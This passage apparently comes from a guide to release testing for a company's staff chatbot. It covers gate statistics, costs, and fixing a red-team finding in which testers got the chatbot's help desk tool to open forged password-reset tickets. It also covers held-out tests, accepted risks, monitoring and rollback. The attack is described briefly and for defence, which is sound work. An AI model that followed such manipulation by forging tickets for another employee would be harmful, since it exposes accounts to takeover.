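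Neither this study nor the interviews measured whether a gate prevents harm after release. Vendors' claims of fewer incidents need particular care because companies often buy a tool after a bad period, when incidents would probably have fallen anyway, and they may tighten access rules at the same time. The numbers are also usually small. If a company has 15 incidents over two equal periods and the underlying rate doesn't change, there is a 15% chance that five or fewer occur in the second period. A buyer should ask how the vendor counted incidents, how many conversations took place, and what happened at similar companies without the tool.

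### False alarms

A gate with many checks will often block a version that has nothing wrong with it. Suppose the gate has 40 independent checks, and each fails wrongly 1% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^40 = 0.33

A team that prepares three releases a week would lose about one of them to chance, and its developers would soon stop taking failures seriously. Each remedy has a price:

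| Remedy | Sound versions blocked | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a failed check, and block only if it fails again | 0.4% | A fault that appears in 60% of runs now blocks the release 36% of the time |
| Demand stronger evidence, so that each check fails wrongly 0.13% of the time | 5% | A drop that the check used to catch 80% of the time now gets caught about 56% of the time, unless the team adds about half as many cases again |
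| Merge the 40 checks into five, each still wrong 1% of the time | 5% | A serious fault on one subject can disappear in an average |
| Block only if two checks fail | 6% | A fault that affects one check gets through |

These remedies apply to rates, not to permission failures or other severe harms. Rerunning a test helps only if the second result is independent of the first. For example, a judge that misclassifies a new style of refusal will probably do so again. A second run with more cases misses fewer real faults than one the same size as the first.

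The 33% figure is uncertain because checks that share a judge or a retriever tend to fail together. To measure the real rate, the company can run the gate 20 times on a version it trusts. If about seven runs fail, the gate is too sensitive.

### What a run costs

The model calls for a test run cost

cases × repeats × (cost of an answer + cost of judging it)

If an answer costs 1 cent and judging it costs 2 cents, running 50 cases five times each costs 50 × 5 × $0.03 = $7.50. A four-message attack costs at least four times as much to run as a single question. In Maiorano's study, each test added about six seconds. At that speed, 250 conversations run one after another would take 25 minutes. Running ten at a time would cut this to a few minutes if the provider's request limits allow it.

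Reviewers' time costs more than the model calls. If the judge flags ten of the 250 replies and someone spends two minutes on each, the review takes 20 minutes, or about $42 at the $1,000 a day that Ofcom assumed. With 20 code changes a day, doing the full run for every change would cost $150 in model calls and take nearly seven hours of review. Running the 50 cases once costs $1.50 per change and takes five minutes, so the repeats can run at night.

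If each attack is tried five times a night, one that works 20% of the time will succeed at least once on about two nights out of three, but one that works 2% of the time will do so on only about one night in ten. Over 30 nights with the same version, the chance of seeing the rarer attack succeed at least once rises to 95%. The company should therefore add up the results across nights as well as looking at each night separately.

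### From a finding to a fix

The last five steps of the Japanese guide cover what happens to a finding such as the forged password reset tickets, which the testers obtained in 7 of 20 conversations and all ten direct calls to the tool. With invented details, the work could go like this:

| Step | Who | Work on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 11. Analyse the results | Testers | Ask how the help desk handles resets, learn that its staff don't check who is asking, and phone the security manager at once |
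| 12. Report the results | Testers; developers check the facts | Describe the attack, what it requires and why it counts as a success; note that the false tickets set off no alert |
| 13. Write the final report | Product manager | Assess the harm to the business and rate the risk at 6, the maximum |
| 14. Plan and carry out improvements | Product manager, with the security and risk departments; executives approve the plan | Name one developer as the owner of the finding, choose measures and set dates |
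| 15. Follow up | Product manager and testers | Report progress to management and retest |

For step 14, the Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes emergency, interim and permanent measures. The emergency measure is to switch off the help desk tool in the live chatbot on the day of the phone call. As an interim measure, the company can turn it back on once help desk staff have agreed to phone every employee before resetting a password. The permanent fix is to make the tool take the name from the employee's sign-in. The institute also wants a mix of measures that prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including changes to how people work.

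Booth and colleagues recommend finding the root cause and then looking for the same weakness elsewhere. Here the root cause is that the tool trusts information supplied by the model. The developer checks the other fields on the ticket and finds that the model also supplies the callback number. An attacker could have put in their own number and answered the help desk's call, which would have defeated the interim measure. The tool should take the number from personnel records instead.

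The testers then repeat the ten direct calls with a colleague's name and a false number. Every ticket should carry the signed-in employee's name and the number on record. They also repeat the 20 conversations. If the attack fails in all 20, that result alone can't rule out a success rate of up to 14%, so the direct calls are better evidence that the fix works. Majumdar and colleagues add that the company must check whether a fix creates new problems. For example, executive assistants may have used the tool to open tickets for their managers and would now need another way.

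The company saves the direct call as a regression test, which runs after every code change to check whether the failure has returned. It adds the four-message conversation to the nightly cases. It also adds a monitoring rule that alerts security staff when one account asks for tickets in three different names in a day. The fix makes these requests harmless, but they may show that someone is looking for a way in.

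The guide calls for dissolving the red team once executives approve the improvement plan in step 14, although step 15 may require another test. The company should reserve the testers' time before they move on, or rely on the retest clause in a consultancy's contract. It also has to keep the attack records, because the institute wants testers to use them to replay the attack after the fix.

### Why stored tests lose value

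Developers see the stored attacks every day and try to block the ones that succeed. If they instruct the model to ignore stories about locked-out colleagues, the stored attack that uses one stops working, but a story about a colleague in hospital may still succeed. After a few months, the chatbot may resist all 50 stored attacks while 15% of new ones get through. The stored tests still show whether old faults have returned, but their pass rate no longer indicates how the chatbot will handle an unfamiliar attack.

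Testers can measure this gap by writing fresh attacks for each major release and comparing the two success rates. It helps if the people writing them didn't build the defences. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees thought that testers who knew how developers had trained a model tended to follow predictable lines of attack. Another described a manager who told testers to skip published attacks because engineers would already have fixed them. A company can leave published attacks out of its fresh set only if its stored tests confirm that those attacks fail.

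Held-out tests are cases that developers never see. For example, when testers write 40 new attacks, they can give a random 20 to the developers and keep the other 20 for release decisions. Developers learn only the total score on the held-out cases. If they need a transcript to fix a fault, that case moves to the regression set and the testers write a replacement.

Even a total score reveals some information about the test questions if the team uses it often. If ten equally good versions each have an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly, and their errors are independent, the highest score among them on a set of 100 questions will be about 86% by luck alone. A team that picks the version with that score and reports it will overstate the version's quality, so it should test the chosen version again on new questions.

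Maiorano expanded the question set from 59 to 133 during the study, using real conversations, earlier failures and new attacks. The lowest task success rate fell from 98% in the early runs to 91.5% later. Maiorano takes the decline as evidence that the system had not overfitted to its tests. But harder questions would lower the score whether or not developers had tuned the system to the old ones. Changing the question set also makes versions of the system difficult to compare. A company can avoid this by keeping a fixed core of questions and reporting results on new ones separately.

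### Accepted risks and lost answers

The company won't fix every problem, and may accept, for example, a chatbot that gives legal advice in 2% of attempts. A written decision should state the measured rate, the reason for accepting it, any other safeguards, and the name of the manager responsible for the possible harm. It should also have an expiry date and list the changes that would reopen it, such as a new model. No one should be allowed to accept the risk of an ordinary employee gaining access to salary data.

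A threshold can also lead a team to accept a risk without anyone deciding to. In Maiorano's study, all 18 runs with 59 or 86 tests had a safety score of exactly 97.0%, above the 95% target. The same cases may have failed every time. A gate that reported individual cases would have prompted someone to decide whether those failures mattered.

Stricter filters reduce some risks but also block useful answers. Suppose employees ask 1,000 questions a day, two of which are attacks. A stricter filter stops 90% of attacks instead of 70%, but it also blocks 3% of ordinary questions instead of 1%. It stops one more attack every two or three days and blocks 20 more ordinary questions each day, which is about 50 for each additional attack. That is probably too many if the attacks only produce legal advice. It might be acceptable for preventing forged tickets, but the fix in the tool does that without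 blocking any questions. The release gate should therefore include a limit on wrongly refused questions.

### Monitoring and rollback

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops and a review of 87 papers for NIST. It found that companies struggle to detect gradual changes in performance, set thresholds for action and combine logs from different parts of a system. Questions from live users also come without correct answers to check responses against, and expert labels are slow and expensive to obtain.

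An expert could label 50 of the staff chatbot's real conversations each week, while software tracks simpler signals every day, such as the share of questions the chatbot declines. If it normally declines 8% of 1,000 daily questions, chance alone will rarely push the figure above 10.6%, which is three standard deviations higher. Real questions vary more than this calculation assumes, for example at the start of the holiday season, so the company should adjust the threshold using a few months of records. A rise could come from a broken index, a stricter model or a poisoned page that makes the chatbot refuse.

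Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are less informative. An interviewee who worked on legal research told van der Maden and colleagues that such signals couldn't show which of many possible failures had occurred. To find the cause, the company needs to log with each answer the retrieved passages and the versions of the model, instructions and document store. These logs contain employees' questions, so they need access limits and a deletion date.

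Booth and colleagues recommend setting criteria in advance for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. The company might switch off the help desk tool after one forged ticket, and restore the previous version if correct answers fall by ten points.

To roll back a RAG application, a company needs the old code and instructions, an index made with the old version's embedding model, and a model that the provider still offers. Restoring last month's document store could bring back deleted customer records and give people access to folders that are now closed to them. The company should therefore restore the old software and index but apply all later deletions and the current access rules before anyone can use the application. A rehearsal in staging will show how long this takes. If the rollback takes more than an hour, the company can switch off the chatbot in the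 meantime and send employees to the handbook.
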